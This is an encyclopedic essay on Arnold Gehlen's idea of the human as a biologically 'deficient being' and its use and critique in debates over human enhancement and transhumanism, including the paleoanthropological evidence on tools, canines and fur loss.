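# Arnold Gehlen's "deficient being" in debates over human enhancement, transhumanism and posthumanism

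## Gehlen's thesis: a poorly equipped animal that lives by technology

The German philosopher and sociologist Arnold Gehlen (1904–1976) called the human being a "deficient being" (*Mängelwesen*), an animal without the specialised organs and reliable instincts by which other animals live. On his account, humans survive by acting. They rework their surroundings, make tools and build a culture that does for them what nature does for other species. The idea has since entered the debate over human enhancement, the use of technology to raise human capacities beyond what restoring health requires. If humans have always lived by making up for what they lack, altering the human body may look like a continuation of the same practice. Whether it is depends on what Gehlen thought humans lack and where he thought they make up for it.

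Gehlen's main statement of the thesis is *Der Mensch* (1940, revised 1955). According to *Man as a deficient being*, a short entry by the German bioethics reference centre DRZE, earlier thinkers had also remarked on human weakness, but Gehlen was the first to build a whole theory of the human being around it.

Gehlen wrote the book as a rising academic under National Socialism. According to Klinger's *Zucht und Leistung* (1997), he joined the party on 1 May 1933 and within days took over the Frankfurt chair of Paul Tillich, whom the regime had removed as politically unreliable. He then held chairs in Leipzig, Königsberg and, in 1940, Vienna. Nazi politics also appear in the text. In the first edition, Gehlen places his general theory of the human logically before race theory, much as general anatomy comes before the anatomy of particular races, and he welcomes the regime's separation of world-view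 from religion. He later cut some of this wording. The cuts leave his biology of missing organs intact, but his account of what keeps such an animal in order is harder to separate from the politics of 1940.

### From missing organs to culture

Gehlen begins by comparing humans with the other higher mammals. Humans have no thick coat, fangs, claws, horns or armour, and they cannot flee at great speed. Their senses are dull, and they have few instincts to guide them. Kusak (2015), in *Antropologia elementarna Arnolda Gehlena*, distinguishes this poor equipment from a lack of specialisation, meaning that the human body, unlike those of other animals, is not suited to a particular environment. Such a creature should have died out long ago, so Gehlen asked what conditions allowed it to survive.

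This lack of fit also affects perception. An animal notices enemies, prey, food and mates, and ignores most other things. Human perception has no such filter, so people also notice things that are biologically useless or even harmful. Gehlen called this condition world-openness, a term he took from the philosopher Max Scheler. It eventually served the species well, but Kusak stresses that for Gehlen it begins as a burden, a flood of unsought stimuli.

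Gehlen also borrowed an example from Scheler. A dog may live in a garden for years and visit every corner of it, yet never form a picture of the whole garden that is independent of where its own body is. It cannot treat its body as one more object in the scene. Scheler thought humans can do this because they have spirit, but Gehlen rejected that explanation and traced the ability to the way humans move, perceive and act.

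The theory therefore centres on action (*Handlung*), by which Gehlen meant activity that changes nature for human use. Klinger quotes the basic thought of the 1940 book, that humans turn the deficiencies of their constitution into means of existence. Gehlen's best example is the brain, which he called a paradoxical organ because, together with the hands, it makes specialised organs unnecessary.

People would wear themselves out if they had to meet every situation afresh. According to Gehlen's principle of relief (*Entlastung*), tools, habits and institutions free them from immediate pressures and constant decisions. A practised movement becomes automatic and leaves attention free for rarer demands. Language brings similar relief, because naming a thing is already a way of dealing with it with the least possible effort, and the speaker can hold off physical action until there is something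 worth doing. Speech is an activity that changes nothing in the world of things, and Gehlen considered this the condition of all theory.

For Gehlen, culture is everything humans have reworked, their "second nature". It includes clothes and weapons as well as law and marriage. *Anthropologie und Ethik bei Arnold Gehlen* (Beller 2010) cites his image of culture as a nest that humans have built into the world. Because humans cannot live outside this nest, Gehlen could call them cultural beings by nature.

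### A myth, a forerunner and a theory of retained fetal traits

The oldest version of the story is in Plato's dialogue *Protagoras*. Epimetheus distributes powers among the mortal creatures. He gives some strength without speed and the weaker ones speed, and he arms some and gives the unarmed other means of survival. When he comes to humans, he has nothing left. His brother Prometheus finds them naked, unshod and defenceless, and steals the technical skill of Hephaestus and Athena for them, together with fire. But people still live scattered and fall prey to wild animals until Zeus, fearing for the species, sends Hermes to bring them respect and justice.

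Rosales Rodríguez (1999), in *Técnica y naturaleza humana*, sees two ways of reading the myth alongside Gehlen. Technical skill may be an addition from outside, a repair to a creature that somebody forgot. Or the myth may be the first attempt to ground technology in human nature itself. (The French philosopher Bernard Stiegler later built a theory of his own on the same story.)

Gehlen named as his forerunner the eighteenth-century philosopher Johann Gottfried Herder, who had described humans as clearly inferior to animals in their natural equipment. Rosales Rodríguez credits Herder with the word *Mängelwesen* too, but Kusak points out that Herder had only the idea and that Gehlen put the word into circulation.

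Gehlen took two biological claims from the Dutch anatomist Louis Bolk (1866–1930). The first is that some human organs, such as the five-fingered hand and the full, even set of teeth, are archaic, because they make sense only as the starting point from which apes developed specialised features such as large canines and shorter thumbs. The second is that other traits, including hairlessness, the vaulted skull and the shape of the pelvis, are fetal states that humans carry into adult life, which biologists call neoteny. Bolk explained neoteny by a slowing of development, which would also account for children's long helplessness and late sexual maturity.

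The idea appealed to Gehlen because it explained a long list of absences by a single process. It also led him to conclude that the ape descends from the human, which he admitted was a crass way of putting it. He reasoned that if the human form is the unspecialised one, it must be the older. Later biological findings count against much of this, as does an objection by the Swiss zoologist Adolf Portmann, whose account of the newborn Gehlen himself used.

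### A comparison or a definition?

Gehlen held that the term "deficient being" has only "transitory value" and is not a "substance concept" (quoted in Nielsen 2023, *Tendenz auf mehr Leben*). He used it to compare humans with animals, not to define what a human essentially is, for which he used the concept of the "acting being".

Nielsen accepts the caveat. On this reading, the unspecialised human body is not a failed animal body, because only an unfinished creature can still develop, and an infant who babbles and pulls faces with no need to satisfy shows a surplus of life. Alonso Fernández (2018) gives the caveat less weight in *Reflexiones en torno a la idea del hombre como ser carencial*, arguing that Gehlen repeats the formula so often, and bases so much on it, that it must count as his central idea of the human being.

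Gehlen's later book on technology, *Die Seele im technischen Zeitalter* (1957), supports Alonso Fernández's reading. In it, Gehlen cites with approval several writers who had derived the necessity of technology from the deficiencies of human organs. He adds that human intellect would be a complete riddle if one could not see it in connection with those deficiencies. Comparing humans with other animals is not enough to support this argument. That humans have less hair than bears explains clothing only if humans at some point stood in the cold without it. The argument therefore needs the premise that humans were biologically under-equipped first and took up technology to compensate (the "deficiency premise"). Gehlen thus dropped the caveat in his explanation of technology, though he had kept to it when defining the human being.

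### Replacing, strengthening, relieving

The 1957 book sorts technologies by what they do for an organ. Some replace organs that humans lack. Weapons do this, and so, probably, did fire when people used it for warmth or safety. Others strengthen existing organs. A stone in the hand strikes far harder than a bare fist, and the microscope and the telephone extend the eye and the ear. A third group relieves organs of effort, as the wheeled cart does by sparing people from dragging loads.

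The aeroplane does all three. It replaces the wings that humans lack, far outperforms any flying animal, and carries passengers enormous distances without effort on their part. Only the first of these functions presupposes a lack, and it is a rather odd one, because people miss having wings only when they think of birds or want to fly. The other two start from organs that already work, but that people want to work better or use less. So even Gehlen's own scheme includes a good deal of technology that is not, strictly speaking, compensation for a natural lack.

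Rosales Rodríguez places the scheme in the line of Ernst Kapp, who in 1877 described tools as projections of human organs, such as a hook modelled on a bent finger or a bowl on a hollow hand. But the two theories differ more than this suggests. Maye and Scholz argue that Kapp asked what humans learn about themselves through their technical works and was not concerned with compensation. Gehlen also insisted that the oldest decisive inventions had no model in nature, citing the fire drill, the bow and arrow, the cutting edge and above all the wheel, an idea so abstract that the old South American high cultures did without it.

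Gehlen thought that people develop technology out of need, but also because they take deep pleasure in anything that runs by itself and returns to its starting point, such as the stars, a clock or an engine. For centuries inventors worked on perpetual motion machines without expecting any practical use from them. Gehlen thought that the same fascination had earlier contributed to magic, which he treated as a kind of supernatural technology for keeping the course of nature regular.

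Technology first replaces organs and, over time, the organic in general. Metal, concrete and plastics replace wood, leather and hemp. Coal and oil replace muscle power, and with them humankind stops depending on what grows back within a year. Drawing on the French philosopher Henri Bergson, Gehlen explains this by arguing that the human intellect copes astonishingly well with lifeless matter and badly with life. He thought his contemporaries knew hardly more about what life is than the first Greek philosophers did.

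The sequence of tool, powered machine and automaton comes from the engineer Hermann Schmidt. With a tool, the user supplies the physical force and the mental effort. A powered machine replaces the user's physical force, and an automaton replaces the mental effort as well, so that it reaches the goal without further human help.

Gehlen explained the last step through what he called the circle of action. A person plans a movement, senses the result, corrects the movement and in time turns it into habit. Regulating devices copy this loop. The thermostat in a water heater measures the temperature the heater has produced and switches the current on or off, whereas an ordinary car is controlled only from outside. In 1957 Gehlen thought a car that steered itself was quite conceivable, and he noted that electronic calculators already solved differential equations better and faster than people did.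 The body regulates blood pressure through a loop of the same form, but he held that the likeness was only one of form. No machine copied cell division, and the synthesis of life was as far off as ever.

### Discipline and institutions

Tools do not make up for humans' weak instincts. Without firm instincts, an animal lacks inner guidance, and Gehlen thought human drives made this worse because they are active all year and supply more energy than immediate needs can use up. His answer in 1940 was *Zucht*, a German word that covers discipline, upbringing and breeding. In his account, people use the energy of some drives to inhibit others, until this becomes part of their habits and character. Education begins this work by force, before the child can understand it, and self-discipline continues it. Gehlen also placed "supreme guidance systems" above the individual.

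Klinger reads Gehlen's whole theory as a justification of the Nazi leader state, with every biological lack turned into a need for leadership. This reading is persuasive for the first edition, because its closing sentence defines the human as the being of *Zucht* and its guidance systems have no obvious check on them.

In the 1950 revision, Gehlen reworked these systems into a theory of institutions, according to the publisher's description of the critical edition of *Der Mensch*. In this theory, law, marriage and property guide people, relieving them of basic decisions and restoring, on a higher level, the certainty of instinct that humans have lost. Gehlen expected insecurity and a slide into chaos where institutions collapse. Critics such as the philosopher Jürgen Habermas have objected that he shields institutions from questioning. Beller, who reports this objection, replies that Gehlen's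 institutions also give people identity and meaning. The reply is fair but doesn't resolve the objection, because institutions can work like instincts only as long as people do not keep asking whether they should obey them.

Almost everything on Gehlen's list of compensations lies outside the body. In 1957 he wrote that intellect spares humans the organic adaptation that animals undergo and lets them change their circumstances to suit themselves. His essays do describe breeding as a genuine and very old technique of the organic, but his example is livestock. The exception is the 1940 book, where Klinger interprets a phrase about the high performance of a particular race as involving racial breeding. In the same book, Gehlen holds people responsible for their own bodies down to the "vegetative depths", but he says that nobody can alter vegetative processes directly and that only work, habit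 and a regular way of life can influence them.

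## Does human deficiency justify enhancement?

Gehlen did not use his account of technology to recommend rebuilding healthy bodies, but it is easy to see how someone might. The argument would run like this:

1. Humans lack the natural equipment by which other animals live.
2. They have always used technology to make up for what they lack.
3. Altering the human body by technology continues the same activity.
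4. Enhancement is therefore natural to humans.
5. Enhancement is therefore permissible.

Suppose, as a test case, that surgeons could give a healthy adult a memory implant that stores whatever she reads or hears and returns it on demand. Like most people, she forgets names and the plots of novels, and she would like to remember them.

### Who makes the argument

Transhumanists hold that humans may and should use technology to overcome their present biological limits. They share much of Gehlen's starting point, though they need not have taken it from him. The transhumanist philosopher Max More read *A Letter to Mother Nature* at a conference in 1999 and revised it in 2009, and the letter does not mention Gehlen. More thanks Mother Nature for the human brain but complains that she gave the sharpest senses to other animals, made humans functional only in narrow conditions, and left them with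 limited memory and poor impulse control. His complaint resembles the myth of Epimetheus, who gave the other animals their abilities and had none left for humans. More then announces seven amendments to the "human constitution". The implant would be a modest start on these changes, one of which would expand working memory.

The premise of continuity comes from another transhumanist, Vita-More (2013), who writes in *The Plausibility of Transhumanism* that if humans have been changing since their earliest days, then change is typical of the species.

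A similar outlook reached American research policy in 2002 with *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, a report based on a workshop organised by the National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce. Schumann (2023), in *Der verbesserungsbedürftige Mensch und die posthumanistischen Kulturen*, dates the bioethical controversy over radical enhancement from this report and the reply that President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics published a year later. Saage (2018) points out in *Human Enhancement and the Anthropology of the "Entire Human Being"* that the report's editors, Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge, used "enhancement" both for treating the sick and for upgrading the healthy. They looked forward to fast connections between brains and machines, and thought that wholly new ethical principles might govern matters such as the acceptance of brain implants.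 Saage objects that this view makes ethics merely follow technology, when ethics ought to be able to judge it.

Saage finds the report's picture of the human being in the oration on human dignity by the Renaissance philosopher Giovanni Pico della Mirandola. In it, God tells Adam that he has no endowment of his own, so that he may choose whatever form he likes. Pico's Adam resembles Gehlen's unspecialised animal, but unlike Gehlen's human, he does not have to act to survive and has nothing to make up for. He is simply free, and God adds that he may also sink to the level of the brutes.

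### Deficient compared with what?

Gehlen called humans deficient in comparison with other animals. By that standard, the memory implant does not make up for a deficiency, because memory is not on his list of what humans lack, and humans already remember things that no other animal can, such as the plots of novels. In his classification of technologies, the implant would strengthen an organ that already works.

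Human memory looks poorer when compared with a machine's. Puzio (2023), in *The Future of Humanity*, quotes an estimate by the transhumanist philosopher Nick Bostrom that the adult brain stores about one billion bits, perhaps a hundredth of what a cheap smartphone holds. Puzio takes this as ranking the brain below the phone. That reading is rather harsh, since Bostrom's sentence compares only storage, but other writers have gone further than comparing storage. *Carried Away with Convergence*, a critical article in The New Atlantis, quotes a contributor to the 2002 report who wondered what intelligence would become without the limits of "the human meat-machine".

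The philosopher Günther Anders had already described the feeling behind such comparisons in *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (1956). He called it "Promethean shame", the shame people feel before the humiliatingly high quality of the things they have made. His example was a companion who hid his hands behind his back at an exhibition of new machines. Anders thought the man was ashamed of having been born instead of manufactured. He took this shame as a sign that people had begun to judge themselves by the standards of their products, and did not consider it a good reason to rebuild the body.

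If machines are the standard, human deficiency follows from technology instead of preceding it, because the same brain counts as more deficient with every new phone. The woman with the implant might find her own memory outdated again within a few years.

Transhumanists also compare humans with a successor who does not yet exist. According to Bostrom, they see human nature as "a work-in-progress, a half-baked beginning". In *The Transhumanist Declaration*, Baily, Sandberg and colleagues (1998) looked forward to overcoming ageing. Max More wants to correct the defects evolution left and then give people abilities beyond those of any human in history. Every human memory is poor compared with that of a being who forgets nothing. But someone has to imagine this being and decide that its life would be better, so the comparison depends on the value judgement it is supposed to support.

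The choice of standard also determines whether the argument for enhancement has a stopping point. A warm coat makes up for missing fur, but machines keep improving, and a better one can always be imagined. More accepts this in his letter, where he rejects any state of final perfection and reserves the right to make further amendments. His position isn't absurd, since education has no natural end either. But someone who would remain deficient after every possible improvement is no longer making up for a lack in Gehlen's sense, and the case for enhancement then rests on a wish for more rather than on need.

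### From the notebook to the implant

Even if people do lack something, that does not settle whether they should make up for it by changing their bodies or by using tools. A notebook can compensate for a poor memory, as a memory implant might. On Gehlen's account, the notebook is the typically human solution, and the implant is an odd return to adapting the organism. The implant might even add to the burden that culture is supposed to relieve, since people would have more to sort out if it kept everything.

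Schumann raises the related worry that if "enhancement" covers every cultural technique that helps people survive, all of human history becomes a dubious story of self-improvement. Vita-More's premise is open to this objection. Writing, spectacles and brain surgery have something in common, but it is too general to show that a justification for one also justifies the others.

But being inside the body is not enough to make an implant morally worse than a notebook. Puzio, who is critical of transhumanism, notes that people have long altered their bodies through diet, training and caffeine, and that some users regard their prostheses as parts of their bodies. Learning to read also changes the brain.

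Whether the memory aid is inside or outside the body matters less than the differences that tend to come with its location. The woman can close a notebook, lend it or throw it away, but she needs another operation to remove the implant, and until then whoever maintains it has some influence over what she remembers. Engineers might reduce these differences, but someone would still have to assess the particular device, its risks and its owner's control over it, and the appeal to continuity was supposed to make that assessment unnecessary.

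### An argument that does without the lack

The philosopher Elif Özmen has a better argument, which Saage reports and rejects. Özmen distinguishes humans' "first", biological nature from their creative "second" nature, which produces culture and technology. She argues that because humans can design and improve themselves, their first nature is "material" that the second may modify. She considers this an expression of the special dignity of human beings and does not think it turns a person into a mere object.

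This is the strongest form of the case for enhancement, because it does not depend on the premise that humans are deficient. The woman may have her implant because shaping oneself is part of being human, and nobody has to decide what standard human memory fails to meet. But the argument no longer shows that enhancement is urgent. An animal that would freeze without clothes has a pressing reason to make them, while one that is merely free to modify itself still needs a reason to do so.

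Gehlen also differs over necessity and freedom from the French thinker Jacques Ellul (1912–1994), whose book *The Technological Society* appeared in French in 1954. Anyanwu, in *Jacques Ellul and Arnold Gehlen on the Anthropology of the Natural*, draws on both as guides to the dispute over transhumanism. Both thought that artificiality is natural to humans, but Gehlen derived technology from the need to survive, while Ellul derived it from human freedom. Ellul did not think that a thing is evil merely because it is artificial, or that nature offers a model of good conduct.

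So far Ellul supports Özmen, but he also thought that people prove their freedom by voluntarily limiting what they do. He foresaw a new type of human, coupled to machines. Others could despise these humans if they wished, but would be inferior to them whenever they had to compete. The first person to get a memory implant may choose it freely, but colleagues who have to keep up with her choose less freely.

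Anyanwu expects Gehlen's account of how technology strengthens and replaces organs to interest researchers on transhumanism. But he draws on Gehlen to recommend education, an ascetic distance from technology, and institutions that limit its use. These recommendations are closer to Gehlen's views than the argument for enhancement is, though they leave open what the institutions should allow.

### Natural and permissible

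Even if altering the body is natural to humans, it does not follow that people may do it. Heilinger (2014), in *Anthropological Arguments in the Ethical Debate about Human Enhancement*, sets out the main reasons. People disagree about what belongs to human nature and often read their own values into it. A fact about what humans are does not by itself establish what they ought to do. Humans have always murdered and exploited each other, for example. Those in power have also appealed to natural differences to justify slavery and the oppression of women. These reasons count equally against rejecting an implant as unnatural.

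Heilinger does not want to give up arguments from human nature altogether, because people care about understanding themselves as human. He proposes to base such arguments on what people agree on after deliberating in public about which human traits matter. As many people as possible would take part, with representatives for those who cannot speak for themselves. He expects them to agree on rather little. His own provisional list has four items: humans are living organisms, they have embodied minds, they need orientation because instinct does not settle what they do, and they determine themselves. The third item is close to Gehlen's view, though Heilinger does not cite him.

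Heilinger's test case is a healthy life of 250 or 500 years. People who lived that long would still be mortal, embodied and in need of orientation, and only their self-determination might suffer. Here he follows the philosopher Bernard Williams, who argued that people with that much time could always put off their choices, until acting lost its point. Heilinger concludes that arguments from human nature permit most enhancements, and he leaves the harder questions to debates about risk, justice and autonomy.

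The memory implant would easily pass this test, unless it undermined its owner's self-determination, for instance by letting the manufacturer decide what she recalled. As far as human nature is concerned, she may have it because nobody has found a good objection of this kind. Human deficiency plays no part in the reasoning.

### Life as a gift

The President's Council on Bioethics, seventeen members led by Leon Kass, replied to the 2002 report with *Beyond Therapy* (2003). According to Saage, the Council welcomed technology that restores failing bodily functions but saw altering healthy bodies as an assault on human dignity. In its view, the physician serves nature by helping the patient heal, whereas the bioengineer tries to master nature. The Council wanted people to respect what is "naturally given" and to accept that not everything in the world is theirs to use as they like.

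The philosopher Michael Sandel, a member of the Council, made this central to his case against perfection. He argues that the drive to control human nature destroys the sense that life is a gift, and with it humility, responsibility and solidarity. More argues that such worries come from fear of the unknown and not from specific, defensible concerns.

More has a point, because a person can be grateful for her memory and still want a better one. The Council does not ask anyone to accept dementia as a gift, so it needs the distinction between therapy and enhancement to determine which parts of their natural endowment people may change. This distinction is hard to draw for memory, because healthy people's memories differ a good deal and most people remember less as they age. Doctors might treat a young man for the same forgetfulness that they consider normal in his grandfather.

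But the Council also had specific concerns that More's reply does not address and that do not depend on believing life is a gift. It warned that evolution has left body and mind in a delicate balance that an ill-considered improvement could upset, and that beyond therapy there are no natural standards to aim at. A doctor who treats amnesia knows roughly what success would look like, but the designer of the implant has no such guide to how much memory is enough. The Council also feared social pressure to conform more than it feared a tyrannical state, which is close to Ellul's point about competition.

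### Portmann's warning and Saage's middle way

Saage rejects both American reports. He does not believe in the fixed human essence he finds in *Beyond Therapy*, because he thinks humans largely make themselves through culture. He also rejects the view, found in the 2002 report and in Özmen's work, that the body is material for redesign. He wants a balance between biological and cultural nature in which neither dominates, and he looks for it in German philosophical anthropology, above all in the work of Helmuth Plessner and the zoologist Adolf Portmann.

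Portmann wrote about "transhumanism" as early as the 1960s, referring to the biologist Julian Huxley. He was thinking mainly of plans to breed better humans. He doubted that they would work and thought that even success would be a step in the wrong direction. Humans live in a tension between an old animal nature, which they must preserve, and a cultural world that keeps changing. Portmann feared that biotechnology would destroy this animal nature in the service of the cultural world.

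His warning is good evidence that a thinker could insist on human openness without treating it as permission to redesign the species. It is a weaker argument against the memory implant. Saage admits that breeding and enhancement differ, but he argues that both aim to steer human evolution artificially. One adult's implant does not steer evolution, since her children will not inherit it. Saage also offers no way to measure the balance he recommends, so it is hard to know whether one implant, or even a million, would upset it. He would leave the decision to public deliberation, but he warns that human autonomy would not survive if enhancement became the norm. That gives us much more reason to worry about everybody having an implant than to refuse one to a particular person.

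### Who counts as deficient

Critics concerned with disability object to the word "deficiency" itself. *Improving Deficiencies?* (Schües 2014), which cites Gehlen, Herder and Plato's *Protagoras*, counts vulnerability, mortality and the need for support among the conditions of human life. Disability is one too, at least for a time. How people experience these conditions depends partly on the world they live in. Puzio adds that every project of improvement presupposes some idea of what is normal and what is lacking, and that transhumanists have made themselves the judges of this. She accuses them of devaluing old, ill or disabled people and of neglecting the suffering that social injustice causes.

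Gehlen's thesis partly escapes the objection because he compares all humans with other animals and doesn't rank any human below another. This equality disappears once people rank one another by capacity. If memory implants became common, employers and examiners might assume perfect recall, and ordinary forgetfulness, which nobody now considers a disability, could become one. The deficiency would be real, but other people's enhancements would have caused it.

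Defenders of enhancement have replies. More leaves it to individuals to decide what they want to change. Heilinger mentions a proposal to give people with weaker cognitive capacities access to enhancement, so that it reduces the inequalities of birth. The critics, for their part, do not object to devices as such. Puzio rejects transhumanism but not the technological improvement of bodies, and she sees prostheses and wheelchairs as a chance to broaden the idea of what a body is. On this view, the woman may well have good reasons for wanting her implant, and these need not include believing that people without one are defective.

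## Objections to the claim that humans are biologically deficient

Human deficiency gives little support to the case for enhancement, and some of Gehlen's critics doubt that humans are deficient. An animal may look poorly equipped only when compared with one that lives differently. Portmann defended weak instincts because they make learning possible. In 1922, eighteen years before *Der Mensch*, the physician Paul Alsberg argued that the human body lost its defences because tools had already replaced them. If Alsberg was right, the deficiency premise reverses cause and effect.

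### Claws and hands

Alonso Fernández argues that if humans are deficient because they lack claws, the tiger is just as deficient because it lacks fingers. He goes through Gehlen's list of what humans lack and finds something positive in each case. Bare skin allows precise touch and conveys a lot to other people. Humans have no fangs or claws, but they have a vocal tract that can produce speech and hands that can do very exact work. He considers even the enlarged brain a specialisation like that of any other organ.

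The lack of fur that Gehlen counted as a deficiency also helps humans stay cool, because sweat cools a bare body better than a furry one. Kamberov, Guhan and colleagues (2018), in *Comparative Evidence for the Independent Evolution of Hair and Sweat Gland Traits in Primates*, found roughly ten times as many sweat glands per unit of skin in humans as in chimpanzees and macaques.

The German philosopher Hans-Eduard Hengstenberg made a related objection in a 1957 chapter arguing that the human being is not a deficient being, which Kożuchowski (2021) translates into Polish in *Czy człowiek jest istotą z brakami*. Hengstenberg held that a creature lacks something only if it ought to have it. A chicken's inability to think does not make it deficient, and Andersen's ugly duckling seemed defective only because it was judged as a duck. In his view, human organs suit a creature that specialises in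 attending to things for their own sake and not only for their use. A hand built for gripping branches would be worse at making tools for every other setting.

Hengstenberg also rejected Gehlen's idea that humans face a flood of stimuli, calling it a pure construction. He argued that a child absorbed in one thing fails to notice many others, so human attention filters from the start. This is a good point, and it does not depend on any view about norms. He is less convincing when he attributes the human interest in things to a spiritual principle that helps to form the body, or when he calls humans biologically the strongest beings on earth because of what they endured in the world wars. Here he replaces Gehlen's standard with one that humans can hardly fail to meet.

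Pointing out that tigers lack hands does not fully answer Gehlen's worry, because a tiger can survive a Siberian winter and a naked human, even with hands, cannot. Humans have this weakness whichever animal they are compared with, but it depends on the place, and the same body may do well enough on a warm savannah. Gehlen's claim requires a time when the human body was inadequate where people actually lived, yet they survived.

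### Weak instincts and early birth

Portmann had a high opinion of animal instinct but refused to conclude that humans are "disinherited paupers" who developed intelligence as compensation. His *Preface to a Science of Man* describes a beach crab barely two centimetres long, with about a cubic millimetre of nervous tissue, that takes its bearings from the sun and allows for the time of day. The human brain weighs some 1,500 grams and has no such inherited skill. But because inherited behaviour does not tie humans to one way of dealing with the world, they can keep learning new ones. Portmann considered this openness their real inheritance.

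Portmann did not think that humans lack instincts altogether. In its first months, an infant smiles at a forehead, eyes and nose seen from the front, whatever the expression. Expressions begin to matter only in the second half of the first year. Portmann admitted that nobody could strictly prove that such behaviour is innate in humans, but he thought it highly probable. He also took up the biologist Conrad Waddington's conjecture that children inherit a readiness to accept authority, without which a group could not pass on its culture. If Waddington was right, learning depends partly on instinct, as well as on freedom from it.

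Portmann's best-known finding concerns birth. Zoologists distinguish newborns that stay helpless in a nest from those that can soon follow their mother. *Zoologie und das neue Bild des Menschen*, his short book first published in 1944, argues that the human infant fits neither group, because its eyes and ears are open and alert but it cannot go anywhere. Portmann concluded that humans descend from ancestors whose young could move about at birth, and that humans are now born very early. A child needs about a year to reach the stage at which other higher mammals are born. It spends that year among people who talk to it, and Portmann called this group a second womb.

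Gehlen cited this early birth as evidence of how precarious humans are. Hengstenberg saw it as evidence against Gehlen, because organs that develop successfully outside the womb are not defective. Portmann's account makes it hard to call weak instinct a defect, since people would lose more than they gained by exchanging their instincts for a crab's. But the ability to learn does not feed a child in its first year. Someone has to look after the child, so an explanation of how humans survived has to include caregivers.

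### Alsberg: the tool before the weakness

Paul Alsberg (1883–1965) was a German physician of Jewish descent who emigrated to Britain in 1934. His book *Das Menschheitsrätsel* (1922) starts from a weak body and a strong mind, as Gehlen's did later, but Alsberg reasons that any surviving animal must be adapted. The ancestors of humans must therefore have had working defences, and something must have made these defences unnecessary. von Kalckreuth, in *Das Fluchttier, das zum Stein griff und Mensch wurde*, reconstructs the process, which runs roughly as follows:

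1. The ancestor is a well-adapted animal that escapes its enemies by running away.
2. On some occasion an individual or a group cannot escape and throws stones at the attacker.
3. Others take up the practice, and later generations keep it.
4. The tool now does work that an organ used to do. A hand still holds the hammer, for example, but no longer has to supply the same force.
5. Survival depends less on the organ, which dwindles or changes to suit the tool. A hand that had to fight as a fist would have become hard and massive, whereas the hand that holds tools became soft and supple.
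6. Better tools allow the body to lose still more of its defences, and the species comes to depend on them.

Alsberg called this development *Körperausschaltung*, the switching-off of the body. He counted words and concepts as tools. If one member of a group can report a predator, the others need not see it themselves, and the concept "poisonous" saves people from testing every plant. Alsberg's idea is close to Gehlen's principle of relief, and Plessner regarded it as an earlier version of that principle.

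Gehlen knew and admired Alsberg's book, but he reversed its causal argument. Ebke, in *«Dilettanten des Lebens»*, quotes a 1971 encyclopedia article in which Gehlen calls Alsberg an outsider of genius and credits him with discovering that intelligence compensates for poor organs. Alsberg had written that the tool caused the body's decline, not the other way around.

Pavanini (2018), in *Non siamo mai stati carenti* ("We have never been lacking"), takes a dilemma from Alsberg. In a harsh environment, an animal as badly equipped as Gehlen's human would have died out before it could invent anything. In a mild one, it would have survived but had no biological need to invent. If the animal was clever enough to produce tools as soon as it needed them, as a defender of Gehlen could say, then it was not deficient. The dilemma is convincing against the idea that a species lost its defences first and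 looked for a remedy afterwards. It has less force if bodies grew slightly weaker and skills slightly better over many generations, though in that case the lack did not come first.

The German philosopher Hans Blumenberg (1920–1996) built on Alsberg in his posthumous *Beschreibung des Menschen*. He was interested in the stone because it acts at a distance, letting the thrower deal with an enemy before it arrives. Language and concepts extend this reach until people can prevent dangers instead of reacting to them. In passages that Alonso Fernández quotes, Blumenberg describes a zone of tools and institutions around the naked body that shields it from natural selection. Humans first built the house, he writes, and could then become its domestic animal. He found it more plausible that the body gradually lost features it no longer needed than that its development stopped at an early stage, as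 Gehlen's source Louis Bolk had supposed. But he doubted that Alsberg's single factor could explain everything.

Von Kalckreuth and Pavanini both ask how, in Alsberg's account, one lucky throw became the habit of a species, since spreading it seems to require a social life and perhaps language, which Alsberg places later. Pavanini adds that Alsberg's argument about animals is circular. Alsberg treats their tool use as accidental because they adapt through their bodies, and says they adapt through their bodies because they have no proper tools. He also treats the environment as fixed, although tools change both the environment and the body.

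Ebke suspects that the theory is Lamarckian, meaning it assumes that the effects of use and disuse pass to offspring. This fault is easier to repair, because natural selection stops preserving an organ once a tool does its work. If the organ takes a lot of resources to grow, individuals with less of it may do better.

The Italian philosopher and ethologist Roberto Marchesini gives the reversal a posthumanist form in *Post-human* (2002). Philosophical posthumanists deny that humans are self-contained or separate from animals and machines. For Marchesini, humans became what they are by joining with tools and other animals, and their sense of incompleteness comes from these partnerships. A shepherd who has worked with a dog for years, for example, may feel helpless without it, though he missed nothing before he had one. This claim is about what people feel they lack, so it can be true within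 a single lifetime and does not depend on Alsberg's account of prehistory. It also fits people who began to find their memories poor once they owned phones.

### Stones, teeth and fur

Alsberg's order of events can be partly tested. The oldest reported stone tools come from Lomekwi in Kenya. Harmand, Lewis and colleagues (2015), in *3.3-Million-Year-Old Stone Tools from Lomekwi 3, West Turkana, Kenya*, described 149 pieces, which they dated using volcanic ash layers and reversals of the earth's magnetic field recorded in the sediment. Archer, Aldeias and McPherron (2020) contested the date in *What Is "In Situ"?*, arguing that the excavators had not established that the stones belong to the layer used to date them.

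The next oldest finds are more secure. In *Expanded Geographic Distribution and Dietary Strategies of the Earliest Oldowan Hominins and Paranthropus*, Plummer, Oliver and colleagues (2023) report flaked tools and butchered hippopotamus bones from Nyayanga, also in Kenya, that are between about 3.0 and 2.6 million years old. Teeth from the same site belong to *Paranthropus*, a side branch of the human family, so the toolmakers may not have been human ancestors.

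*Australopithecus afarensis*, a human relative that lived in East Africa at the time of the Lomekwi tools, had a brain of around 450 cubic centimetres, about a third of the present human average. Most of the growth in brain size came later, in the genus *Homo*. Making stone tools therefore did not require a large brain, and Alsberg's order holds to that extent. The sequence does not prove that tools made the brain grow, because diet, climate and group life were also changing.

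Teeth are harder for Alsberg to explain. *Ardipithecus ramidus*, a human relative that lived in Ethiopia 4.4 million years ago, already had small, blunt canines, more than a million years before the oldest known stone tools. *Paleobiological Implications of the Ardipithecus ramidus Dentition* (Suwa, Kono and colleagues, 2009) connects these canines with less fighting among males. Alsberg could reply that sticks rot and that a thrown stone looks like any other stone. The reply is reasonable, since chimpanzees also use sticks and unworked stones, but it makes his theory depend on early tool use for which nobody can find evidence.

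Fur does not fossilise, but genes and lice give rough dates for its loss and for clothing:

- Rogers, Iltis and Wooding (2004), in *Genetic Variation at the MC1R Locus and the Time since Loss of Human Body Hair*, used variation in a gene for skin colour. They reasoned that dark skin became an advantage once fur no longer kept off the sun, and put the loss at least 1.2 million years ago.
- Toups, Kitchen and colleagues (2011), in *Origin of Clothing Lice Indicates Early Clothing Use by Anatomically Modern Humans in Africa*, estimated when the lice that live in clothes split from head lice. Their result was at least 83,000 and possibly 170,000 years ago.

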